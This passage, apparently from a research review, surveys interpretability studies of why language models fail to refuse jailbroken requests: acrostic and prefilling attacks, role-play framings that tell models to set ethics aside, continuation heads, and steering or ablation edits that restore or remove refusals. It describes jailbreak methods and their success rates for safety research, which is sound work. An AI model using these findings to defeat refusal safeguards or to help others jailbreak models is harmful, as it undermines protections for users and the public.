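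If the new-sentence features only promoted the word "However", both versions should have ended in a direct refusal. Because the endings differed, these features must also have affected which earlier tokens the model attended to, and the refusal depended on that effect. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it shows how the model selects the word but not what allows it to refuse. This also leaves a gap in the explanation of the earlier failure, in which attention apparently did not connect the word "bomb" with the user's instruction.

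Researchers at Anthropic later developed a method for filling it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that an attention head assigns to an earlier token. If the state $x_q$ at the current token and the state $x_k$ at the earlier one are each approximately a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

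$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features at the current and earlier tokens, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix the head learned in training. The full version adds terms for constant biases and for whatever the features don't capture. A pair of features raises the head's attention to the earlier token if its contribution is positive and lowers it if the contribution is negative.

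Applied to the acrostic, this method could show which features on the word "bomb" interact with which features on the user's instruction, and whether any of them reduce attention between the two. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate it on other Claude 3.5 Haiku behaviour, including repeating a name, finding antonyms and answering multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that because earlier tokens compete for a head's attention, explaining why a head did not attend to one token may require examining all the others, and that the method does not yet identify the important inhibitory effects automatically. These limitations matter for the acrostic because the question there is why a connection did not form.

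### The pull to continue in other models

Competition between refusing and continuing also appears in open-weight models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) reports that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models given unfinished harmful sentences tended to refuse only after the sentence had ended. Moderately strengthening neurons associated with sentence endings made refusals come earlier in the two models on which this was tested. The experiment used neither an acrostic nor an attribution graph, so it independently supports the role of sentence boundaries.

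Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competition in individual attention heads. They studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B under a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They found a small set of heads with a large influence on the output, then switched these heads off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the jailbreak succeeded less often.

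In Llama 2 7B, the jailbreak worked on 16.0% of requests from one standard collection. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold reduced this to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads by the same factor raised it to 64.2%. But the test doesn't fully justify these labels, because any head that helps the model comply would count as a continuation head, whatever else it does. Deng and colleagues also cut each response off after 32 tokens, so they could have missed a refusal at the end of a long first sentence.

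Neither study settles whether the tendency to continue an answer is a specific weakness of safety training or an ordinary property of language models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) addresses this question with small open-weight models and an attack called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Those words come after the request, so they cannot change the model's internal state at the request. The four models registered the harm before the answer began, even when they went on to answer. A probe at the end of the prompt gave those answered requests average harm scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

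Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the response to the supplied opening. In a base model, this reduced the share of continuations with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. Since this model had no learned refusal to override, the opening seems to influence the continuation mainly through ordinary text prediction.

A strong harm signal still had some influence when the pull was weaker. With a less forceful opening, a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29, and the refused requests tended to have somewhat higher harm scores. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. This evidence is modest, since it comes from a single-author preprint with few requests, but it is consistent with two tendencies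 whose relative strength decides the outcome.

The timing of the harm signal mattered too. Kwon added the harm direction back into the model's states during the opening words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it only in the first half of this stretch restored refusals to 42%, about as many as adding it throughout, while adding it only in the second half restored just 6%, even at double strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, could still refuse when it began the next sentence. The two results are compatible if the tendency to continue grows within a sentence and weakens at its end, but Kwon did not test sentence boundaries in this experiment.

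### A spelled-out word that produced more refusals

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, again as a preliminary result. This prompt spelled "bomb" as separate letters, which the model only had to join. They expected the model to refuse slightly less readily than it did with the plain question, but more readily than with the acrostic. Instead, it refused at once.

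At first the graph resembled the one for the plain question. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making a bomb among the causes, and the word "make" only weakly influenced one early harmful-request feature. This appeared to conflict with the explanation of the acrostic, in which the model refused only after connecting the bomb with a request to make one.

The graph implied that changing the verb should make little difference, and the researchers checked. When they asked how to detect a bomb instead of how to make one, the model still refused. It also answered as if the user had wanted to create a weapon. Their comparison of prompts shows how unusual the spelled-out version was:

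| How the user gave the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refused | Answered |
| In the acrostic | Began to answer, then refused | Answered |
| As separate letters | Refused | Refused |

Spelling out the word in the question about detection made the model more likely to refuse, so refusal did not depend only on how clearly the model identified the request. One feature for bombs promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain version of the question, which the model answered. That feature alone therefore cannot explain the refusal.

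When Chen and Lindsey traced the other inputs to the early harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes, so the cause of the refusal remained unknown. They suggest that the separated letters may have resembled jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training. A feature for disguised text that fed the harmful-request features would directly support this explanation, but they did not find one.

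The researchers had more success explaining why the model misdescribed the question. In its refusal, the model wrote that it did not give advice about "creating" weapons, although the user had asked about detection. The graph for "creating" shows the bomb concept combining with features for naming something the assistant would refuse to do. The opening words had already committed the model to a refusal, and creating a bomb was a more fitting thing to refuse than detecting one.

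Two interventions supported this account. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", the features for "making" fell to 1% of their original activity. The model then completed the sentence with a refusal to identify or detect particular people, which is unrelated to bombs. When they suppressed the refusal features instead, the features for "making" disappeared and the model correctly named bomb detection as the subject.

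The need to finish a coherent sentence can therefore prolong a refusal as well as an answer. In the acrostic, it kept the model giving information after the harm features had become active. In the spelled-out prompt, it led the model to write that the user was asking for something dangerous. A statement in a refusal is weak evidence of how the model represented the original request, because the model may have written it to complete a sentence it had already started.

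### What might carry over to fiction

Lindsey and colleagues did not trace a prompt framed as fiction, and they caution that different jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms. Any conclusion about fiction drawn from the acrostic jailbreak is therefore an inference.

The failure to decode the word does not carry over to framed requests, because a framing leaves the dangerous words readable. The failure to connect topic and request might carry over, depending on where the framing puts them. The role-play templates of Chowdhury and colleagues keep the verb and its object together, so features like those for making a bomb should become active about as easily as they do on a plain question. Other framings mention a dangerous subject in one place and give the instruction in another. The model then has to connect the two through attention, as it did in the acrostic, although in a story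 both parts are in the user's message. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether models have a general difficulty joining information in the prompt with information in the response, but a framing that is complete before the answer begins would not test that directly.

The acrostic prompt also activated features related to recipes, which contributed to the model's compliance. The user's instruction was worded like an everyday request, which may have helped the model treat it as one. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether making a prompt resemble a harmless kind of request is an effective strategy in general. Fiction is also a harmless kind of request, so storytelling features might have a similar effect. If so, a model could represent the dangerous activity correctly and still handle the prompt as creative writing.

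A disguise can also make a model more likely to refuse, as the spelled-out word did. If a model has learned to associate certain role-plays with jailbreaks, it might refuse more often in those role-plays, whatever the request. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request in the role-plays that Wei and colleagues tried, which is consistent with this.

Pressure to continue might also affect fiction, but only once the answer has begun. In the acrostic, the model started to comply because it had not yet represented the request. That doesn't explain why a model would start to comply when a story contains the request in readable form. Once the model has started, the character's voice and the plot could add to the grammatical pressure to continue, since a refusal would break the scene as well as the sentence. Kwon's base-model result makes this plausible because it suggests that the pressure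 comes from ordinary text prediction, which also applies to stories.

Grammar alone could hardly keep a long harmful answer going, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused at the first sentence boundary after the harm features became active, and a story of several paragraphs has dozens of sentence boundaries. If a model continues to produce dangerous content throughout such a story, either its harm signal has stayed weak or something that lasts longer than a sentence is preventing the refusal. Measuring the harm features at the end of each sentence would help show which is true.

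## Does the harm signal survive when the request is placed inside a role-play?

In the models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, placing requests inside a role-play preserved most of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests at the words of the request, but little of it where the answer begins. This fits the hypothesis that a model can register harm and still not refuse. The study is the most direct test available because it measures plain and role-play versions of the same requests at both positions. However, the role-plays were professional exercises rather than stories, and part of the result follows from how language models process text.

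### Four versions of each request

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The harmful requests came from two public collections for testing refusals, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400 requests). Each model received every harmful request and its harmless counterpart, both on their own and inside the same framing.

Each of the four framings begins with a persona and an assignment, then gives a scenario that presents the request in quotation marks, and ends with instructions about the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The rules always tell the model to set ordinary ethical limits aside. The study therefore measures the combined effect of role-play and direct instruction, and a persona without such rules might have a much smaller effect.

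A rule-based program and then GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, labelled each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else. Chowdhury and colleagues then divided the requests that a model refused in plain form into a reversal group, where the model stopped refusing once the request was framed as role-play, and a retained group, where it still refused. Comparing the groups shows whether the internal change accompanies the change in behaviour or just the role-play framing.

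The reversal group was much larger because the framings ended most refusals. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts also included a system message that the framed prompts lacked. When the researchers kept this message the same throughout a later experiment, refusal in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4% on average, so the missing message cannot explain most of the drop.

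The fall in refusal rates is more certain than the exact rates. Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests in the main test but 98.8% in the later experiment, which used 257 of those requests with new responses and separate labels.

### How to score what is left of a contrast

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the model's states over all harmful requests in a group and subtracted the average over their harmless counterparts. Doing this for the plain prompts gives the plain contrast, $r$, and doing it for the framed prompts gives the framed contrast, $\delta$. The score is their inner product divided by the squared length of the plain contrast:

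$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the framed contrast is as strong as the plain one along the plain contrast's direction. A score of 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction, and a negative score means the contrast has reversed.

Suppose again that a state has only two numbers. At the request position, the plain contrast is (4, 0) and the framed contrast is (3, 1). Their inner product is 4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 12, and the squared length of the plain contrast is 16, so the score is 12/16 = 0.75. At the response-start position, the plain contrast is (5, 0) and the framed contrast is (0.5, 1), so the score is 2.5/25 = 0.10.

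The second number in each framed contrast does not affect the score, because the plain contrast is zero in that direction. The score can therefore be low because the framed contrast is shorter than the plain one or because it points in a different direction. It equals the ratio of their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, the length ratio falls from 0.79 at the request to 0.22 at the start of the response, and the cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.45.

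### Strong at the request, weak before the answer

The table shows scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers and over all framings with a score. Qwen3 has no retained group because it refused none of the framed requests.

| Collection | Model | Request position, refusal reversed | Response start, refusal reversed | Response start, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
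| AdvBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.09 | none |

At the request position, the scores of the reversal and retained groups differed by at most 0.063, so the outcome was only weakly related to how much of the contrast survived there. At the response start, the retained group scored about 0.15 to 0.21 higher. But even when the model still refused, well under half of the plain contrast remained, so refusal evidently doesn't require the full signal.

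Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The relay is the connection between representing harmful content and using that information to refuse.

Some retained groups were very small, and none contained more than six requests under the academic framing. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, leaving out the framings with few retained refusals and using one plain contrast, computed from separate requests, as the reference for both groups. The retained group still scored 0.22 to 0.45 higher, and all 18 confidence intervals excluded zero. These checks reuse many of the same requests, so they are not 18 independent confirmations.

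The individual framings show a similar relation to the one between groups, although four framings are too few to establish a trend. In Llama on HarmBench, the reversal group's score at the response start was 0.15 with the military framing, and the model refused 1.0% of the requests in that framing. With the historical framing, the score was 0.41 and the model refused 21.0%. The other two framings were in between on both measures.

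On AdvBench, the framed contrast at the request kept 88% to 99% of its plain length in the reversal groups, and its cosine with the plain contrast was above 0.8. At the response start, it kept only 17% to 29% of its length, and its direction also changed more, with a cosine between 0.29 and 0.53. The loss of length distinguished the two groups more reliably than the change in direction did. It was greater for reversed refusals in all 20 settings that the researchers could compare, whereas the cosine was lower for them in 13.

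### What the scores leave open

The high score at the request is weaker evidence than it looks. The instructions containing the rules about ethical limits come after the request, and later text cannot change earlier states. Only the persona and the scenario could have lowered the score there, however strongly the instructions affected the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture partly explains the preserved contrast and that the comparison does not isolate a failure to transfer information.

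A harmful request and its counterpart also differ in wording, and those differences appear in both the plain and framed versions. Some of the contrast at the request would survive the framing even if the model represented only vocabulary. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes wording specific to one pair, but not words that many harmful requests share. The score therefore shows that the model still distinguishes the two sets of requests, and harm is the most natural description of the difference but not the only possible one.

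That description also depends on the counterparts, and the researchers did not have them independently validated. Five AdvBench counterparts were identical to the harmful requests, and the researchers excluded those pairs from the scores. Gemma refused 18.1% of the plain AdvBench counterparts, while Llama and Qwen2.5 refused under 2%. Either some counterparts still sounded dangerous or Gemma was overcautious.

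Harmless requests are a less clear baseline when they are placed inside the framings. In a later test of two framings on AdvBench, GPT-5.1 judged between 19.6% and 32.8% of the answers to harmless requests to be harmful, depending on the model. The framing may have led the models to produce unrequested dangerous content, or the judge may have misread defensive advice. In the first case, the contrast at the start of the response could have shrunk partly because the harmless requests became more like the harmful ones. The score cannot show which group's average changed, because it uses only the difference between the two.

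The missing system message is a smaller concern than the wording. The missing message could have strengthened the plain contrast in three of the models and so lowered their framed scores. But Gemma's plain and framed prompts did not differ in this way, and its scores followed the same pattern.

### Repairing and removing the signal

If the weakened contrast at the response start is part of why the model stops refusing, restoring the contrast should make it refuse again. The researchers computed a repair vector by subtracting the framed contrast from the plain one, which in the two-number example gives (5, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (4.5, −1). They added multiples of this vector to the states of framed harmful requests at every response-start token, in one layer at a time.

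At the best setting for each framing, refusal returned to 100% in Llama, to between 71% and 100% in Qwen2.5, and to between 76% and 100% in Gemma. Qwen3's results varied far more. On AdvBench, the repair raised refusal by 99.2 points in the security-exercise framing but by only 0.2 points in the military one.

In the opposite test, ablation, the researchers took plain harmful requests that the models had refused and removed the part of each response-start state that lay along the plain contrast. At the strongest settings, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of these requests. But the same edit reduced Qwen3's refusals by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench, so its refusals apparently do not depend on this one direction in one layer.

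Both edits did more than restore or remove the signal. The best repairs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast. The strongest ablations subtracted two to three times the component they targeted, and subtracting a component twice reverses it, so a state that scored 5 along the direction ends up at −5. The results show that the direction can control refusal, but not how much a loss of the size that role-play causes would matter by itself.

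The researchers also used the same requests to compute these edits and to choose the best settings, which tends to exaggerate the effects. In a stricter test, included in an earlier version of the paper, Chowdhury and colleagues compared each complete framing with a rearranged version that kept the persona, task and rules but put the request last. They computed a direction from the difference on one set of requests and subtracted it on another.

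The edit raised refusal in the complete framings from 0.6% to 78.6%, whereas random directions of the same length changed average refusal by no more than 1.2 points. In a follow-up, the edit raised refusal by 75.1 points when applied at the start of the response, but by only 1.8 points when applied to the last five tokens of the request. This supports the idea that the model decides whether to refuse just before it answers, after it has read the request.

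The direction also overlapped with the signal behind ordinary refusals. With one layer and strength fixed for each model, the whole edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the part along the plain contrast raised it by 38.3 points by itself. Role-play therefore seems to work mostly by weakening the signal that makes the model refuse plain requests, with only a small separate effect.

These edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests, so a renewed refusal does not prove that the model's original recognition of harm is influencing its response again. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore treat the edits as ways to explain the models' behaviour, not as defences.

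### Persona, scenario and instructions

The researchers tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions to find out which part of a framing matters. The averages below cover both collections and all four framings for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

| Parts of the framing present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
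| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona by itself raised harmful compliance by 3.7 points, the scenario by 5.4 and the instructions by 12.5. The full framing raised it by 66 points, compared with about 22 for the sum of the separate effects. The scenario was little more than an introduction and quotation marks, but it added 39.4 points when the instructions were also present.

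Refusal rates alone don't fully measure the effect of the framing. The models refused about equally often whether the scenario was combined with a persona or with instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the instructions. With the persona, more of the answers that weren't refusals gave no real help.

With Qwen3 included, the scenario raised compliance by 35.0 points more when the instructions were present than when they were absent. With a persona also present, the scenario's effect was 9.2 points smaller with the instructions than without them, perhaps because compliance was already high. About 16% of the labels in the four-model data were uncertain, and in the worst case, relabelling those responses could reverse either result. Even then, adding the scenario to the instructions would raise compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario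 would raise it by at least 17.9 points.

The researchers then looked for these effects at the start of the response. For each part of a framing, they moved the model's state towards its average without that part and tested the edit on 258 held-out AdvBench pairs. With no persona in the prompt, undoing the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13.2 points (Qwen3) to 71.7 points (Gemma), and undoing the instructions reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. When the framing included a persona, several of the edits had almost no effect in the Qwen models.

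The scenario edit increased refusal of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In Qwen2.5, refusal rose by 36.1 points for harmful requests and 13.9 points for harmless ones. In Llama, the increases were 59.2 and 33.5 points. In Gemma, refusal of harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 88.6%, so the edit made the model refuse almost everything. The Gemma result is therefore the weakest evidence that a harm signal regained its influence, even though it shows the largest drop in harmful compliance.

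Personas had a modest effect on their own, but they added 31.2 points when combined with a scenario and 24.5 when combined with the instructions. Broader work on personas suggests that a model can play a character and still refuse requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how far a model's state moves from its default assistant character, gives a Qwen model the role of a broker who arranges insider trading. As the model began to fulfil unethical requests, its state moved away from the assistant end of the axis. When the researchers limited this movement, the model still accepted the role but refused the requests or offered ethical alternatives. The study measures persona, not harm, so it does not show whether the model ever registered the requests as harmful.

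### Three attention heads in Llama

The edits described so far change a model's whole state at a given layer. Chowdhury and colleagues also searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that carry the effect, using AdvBench requests framed as a security exercise. They ran the model on a prompt with the instructions but no scenario and recorded the outputs of particular attention heads at the start of the response. They then ran it on the same request with the scenario added, replacing those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. If the heads carry the scenario's effect, the model should behave more as though the scenario were missing.

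Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 had the largest effect, reducing harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raising refusal by 62.8 on the 258 test requests. For the instructions, the strongest single site was the multilayer perceptron in layer 10, which reduced compliance by 33.3 points. A group of three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5 points.

Two random groups of three heads from layer 15 did not reproduce the scenario result. One hardly changed compliance, and the other increased it by 16.3 points. A third random group reduced compliance by 37.2 points, but it included one of the selected heads.

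Replacing the outputs of the three scenario heads with those from the same request without the scenario brought back refusal of harmful requests. It changed refusal of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. A general push towards refusal would have affected both kinds of request, so this result is more informative than the broad edits. The result suggests that the heads transmit something that depends on the request being harmful and that the scenario disrupts it.

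With the scenario and instructions in place, only 14.3% of Llama's answers to the harmless requests were useful before the edit. Helpfulness was already too low to drop much, so the experiment does not show that the edit leaves it intact.

The replacements also don't show a complete path. The researchers tested whether the layer-10 perceptron worked through the layer-12 heads by replacing the perceptron's output while holding those heads at their normal values. The perceptron's effect stayed the same, so the test didn't support that route. It also remains unclear whether the influential components act through the contrast that their scores measure. The loss of contrast and the heads that control refusal may reflect the same mechanism, but the study hasn't established a link between them.

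### Acting out a scenario or analysing it

The three heads may respond to instructions to act out a scenario rather than analyse it. The researchers wrote three pairs of prompts to test this. In each pair, one version asked the model how to carry out an activity and the other asked it to analyse or assess the same activity. The request and the rest of the framing stayed the same.

Llama refused every request in the versions about carrying out the activity. In the analysis versions, it complied harmfully with 53.1% to 81.2% of the requests, depending on the wording. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs from the carrying-out versions into the analysis versions, harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. Copying the outputs of random heads changed it by at most 3.1 points.

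Comparisons between prompts with the same meaning weaken the support this result appears to give. If the heads responded to the difference between acting and analysing, copying their outputs from one analysis prompt to another should have changed compliance little. Instead, compliance fell by 12.5 points in one case and rose by 25.0 in another. The heads are sensitive to the instruction, but they may be responding to particular words. The samples were also small, with 32 requests in each panel.

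The test doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either, because every version kept instructions that described the task as a simulation. If anything, the behaviour suggests that much of the effect of these framings comes from the language of professional analysis. A user who asks for an assessment of something dangerous sounds like an analyst, although the answer may contain the same details as the answer to a user who openly asks how to do it.

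### Written reasoning, a larger model and automated prompts

Qwen3 has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons in writing before it answers, and this might help it detect a harmful request. With thinking on, it still gave harmful responses to 91.1% of the framed AdvBench requests and 87.9% of the framed HarmBench requests. The study took its response-start measurement before the reasoning began, so the scores cannot show whether the model registered the harm during the reasoning.

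The contrast changed differently in thinking mode. At the response start on AdvBench, it kept 38% of its plain length, compared with 20% with thinking off, but its cosine with the plain contrast fell from 0.29 to 0.14. On HarmBench, it kept 46% of its length, with a cosine of 0.08. Much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore remained, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one for plain prompts. This makes a low score in thinking mode poor evidence that the model has lost the distinction.

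The security-exercise framing was much less effective on Llama 3.1 70B than on the smaller models. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the model still refused 64.8% of the requests. This single framing therefore left a large group of refusals to compare with the harmful responses, which the smaller models mostly lacked. The response-start score was 0.07 when the framing led to harmful compliance and 0.17 when the model kept refusing, while the request scores were 0.74 and 0.78. These scores are averages over all layers, so they aren't directly comparable with the table for the smaller models, but the pattern is the same.

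The researchers also tested whether the result depended on their four framings. They generated new role-play prompts with a procedure modelled on GUARD, an existing method for producing jailbreaks automatically, and tried three of them on each of 50 AdvBench requests. At least one prompt succeeded for 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model. In the successful cases, the request scores were between 0.88 and 0.94 and the response-start scores between 0.05 and 0.09. The sample is small and the researchers did not compare these cases with failed prompts, but the scores make it less likely that wording peculiar to the four framings explains the original result.

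### Replication and real stories

No independent group appears to have replicated the study, and nobody seems to have made the same measurements on narrative fiction. The closest work on internal states separates what a prompt asks for from how it presents the request. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small module on the internal states of language models without changing the models' parameters. Each pair of training prompts shared either a goal or a framing, but not both. Some of the framings were film scripts.

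They start from a simple model of the decision. Carrying out a task has several benefits and drawbacks, $r_T$ and $b_T$, and the framing $F$ determines how much weight each of them receives:

$$\Pi = \omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T)$$

The language model complies if the weighted total $\Pi$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a task scores +2 for usefulness and −3 for danger. If both weights are 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a framing halves the weight on danger, the total becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the model complies, although its estimate of the danger has not changed.

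This is a formal version of the idea that a model can register harm without refusing, but Farzam and colleagues assume the idea rather than test it. They found that the signals for goal and framing were concentrated at different layers, and they used the framing signal to detect jailbreaks. A module can extract the goal from a framed prompt, which suggests that the model still represents the goal inside the framing. This does not show that the model treats the goal as harmful, because the same method would also recover a harmless goal.

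*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) comes closer to real fiction. It uses 40 short cyberpunk tales, each with a harmful request embedded in the plot, and asks the model to analyse the story in terms of standard narrative functions. The approach weakened refusals across models. The paper hypothesises that narrative and stylistic cues weaken safety constraints by changing a model's attention patterns, but leaves this for future research to test.

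The influential heads in Llama make an effect on attention plausible, but testing it on stories would require a different design. In the role-plays studied by Chowdhury and colleagues, the request is a single quoted passage, so the researchers knew which tokens to measure and could replace the passage with a harmless counterpart. In a story, the harmful content may be spread over several sentences of plot and dialogue, so there may be no single passage to measure, and creating a harmless counterpart could require rewriting much of the story.

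## Do jailbreaks weaken the model's perception of harm or only its refusal?

In the role-play prompts of Chowdhury and colleagues, most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request, but little remained at the start of the response. Two earlier studies covered a wider range of jailbreaks and seem to contradict each other. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that many jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a prompt as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Both groups studied directions in the states of open-weight chat models, so their results should be comparable.

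### A drop that does not predict success

Ball and colleagues collected 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play and story-like prompts, and tested them on four models. For each class, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's states on the jailbreak prompts and on the plain requests. Steering a model against one class's vector also made other, quite different classes less effective. This suggested that many jailbreaks share a mechanism, and a weaker perception of harm was an obvious candidate for that mechanism.

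They therefore computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless counterparts, and measured at each token how closely the model's states matched it. At the tag that ends the instruction, the match was weaker for many jailbreak prompts than for plain requests. But the size of the drop did not correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded.

If weaker perceived harm fully explained why jailbreaks work, those with the largest drops in the harm signal should have worked best. They might not, even if weaker perceived harm is what stops the refusal. A model may stop refusing once the signal falls below some threshold, so further drops make no difference. Success also requires a useful answer, and a heavily encoded request could lose its harm signal but still fail because the model can't decode it. Even so, a large drop under a role-play prompt does not show that the drop made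 the prompt work.

The transfer of the jailbreak vector is also weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. Joad and colleagues found that any of 11 different directions could raise refusals, so an edit can make a model refuse again without undoing whatever the jailbreak did to it.

In the abstract of their March 2026 version, published at a computational linguistics conference, Ball and colleagues still report that effective jailbreaks "noticeably reduce a model's perception of prompt harmfulness". This assumes that their direction measures perceived harm, which Zhao and colleagues dispute because at the template tokens it might measure refusal instead.

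### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues began by observing that three models refused less often when the template tokens after the request were left out. They took this as a sign that a model may not fully form its refusal until it processes those tokens. The drop alone doesn't show this, because all three models still refused most of the requests, and prompts without those tokens also differ from the ones the models were trained on.

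A better test has to distinguish harm from refusal. A model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either property. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

They first averaged the states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, which gave two centres, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, for each layer and position. They then scored every exception by comparing its state $h$ with both:

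$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

A positive score places the request in the harmful cluster, and a negative score places it in the harmless one. For example, suppose the harmful centre is (5, 0) and the harmless centre is (0, 5). A state of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8 with the harmful centre and 0.6 with the harmless one, so its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and it falls in the harmful cluster. If the model had accepted this request, its state would be grouped by the request's harmfulness rather than by the model's behaviour.

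At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless centre. This held in all three models and across layers. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the position of these requests matched whether the model had accepted or refused them.

The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3 refused one about how to "strangle options" to make money. At the end of the request, such questions mostly fell in the harmless cluster, so the score there can't just be a count of violent words.

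The accepted harmful requests are less directly comparable. The models refused almost everything in the two collections that supplied the refused requests, so many of the accepted ones had to come from a third, SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of topics. Zhao and colleagues also set the boundary between the clusters at zero for simplicity and note that a different value may be best.

The researchers repeated the scoring at several nearby positions, including the two tokens before the end of the request and each template token. Only the scores at the last token of the request separated both kinds of exception by harm in all three models. This supports measuring at that token, but it doesn't mean that a model stores harm only there. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof and allow that models may encode harm and refusal in several interleaved ways.

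### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Clustering shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model can use it. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token, then added each one to the model's states on harmless requests. At the best layer for each direction, Llama 3 refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions were also nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with an average cosine of about 0.1.

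Both edits can lead to a refusal, so refusals alone can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore used a reply-inversion test, in which they followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that registers more harm should then give the agreeable answer, "Certainly".

| Request | Edit | Typical answer |
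|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction did more than push the model towards refusing. It moved the answer to the harmless request away from "No", where a push towards refusal alone should have left it. In both models where the researchers compared them, directions from the end of the request also shifted the answer more than directions from neighbouring tokens did.

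The test is less informative about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it also expresses refusal, so an edit that promotes refusal words would keep the answer at "No" however the model judged the request. Subtracting the direction tended to produce agreeable answers, which fits this explanation. The refusal direction may therefore carry some information about harm that the test does not detect.

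The researchers also applied the two edits at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction did almost nothing there, so they applied it to all the tokens, including the template. Similarly, Chowdhury and colleagues found that an edit which restored refusals when applied at the start of the response had almost no effect when applied at the end of the request.

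### Suffixes, persuasion and templates

To study jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues averaged the clustering score over all $L$ layers, once at the end of the request and once at the last template token. The first average is the model's "belief" of harmfulness, in their terms, and the second uses the centres for refused and accepted requests:

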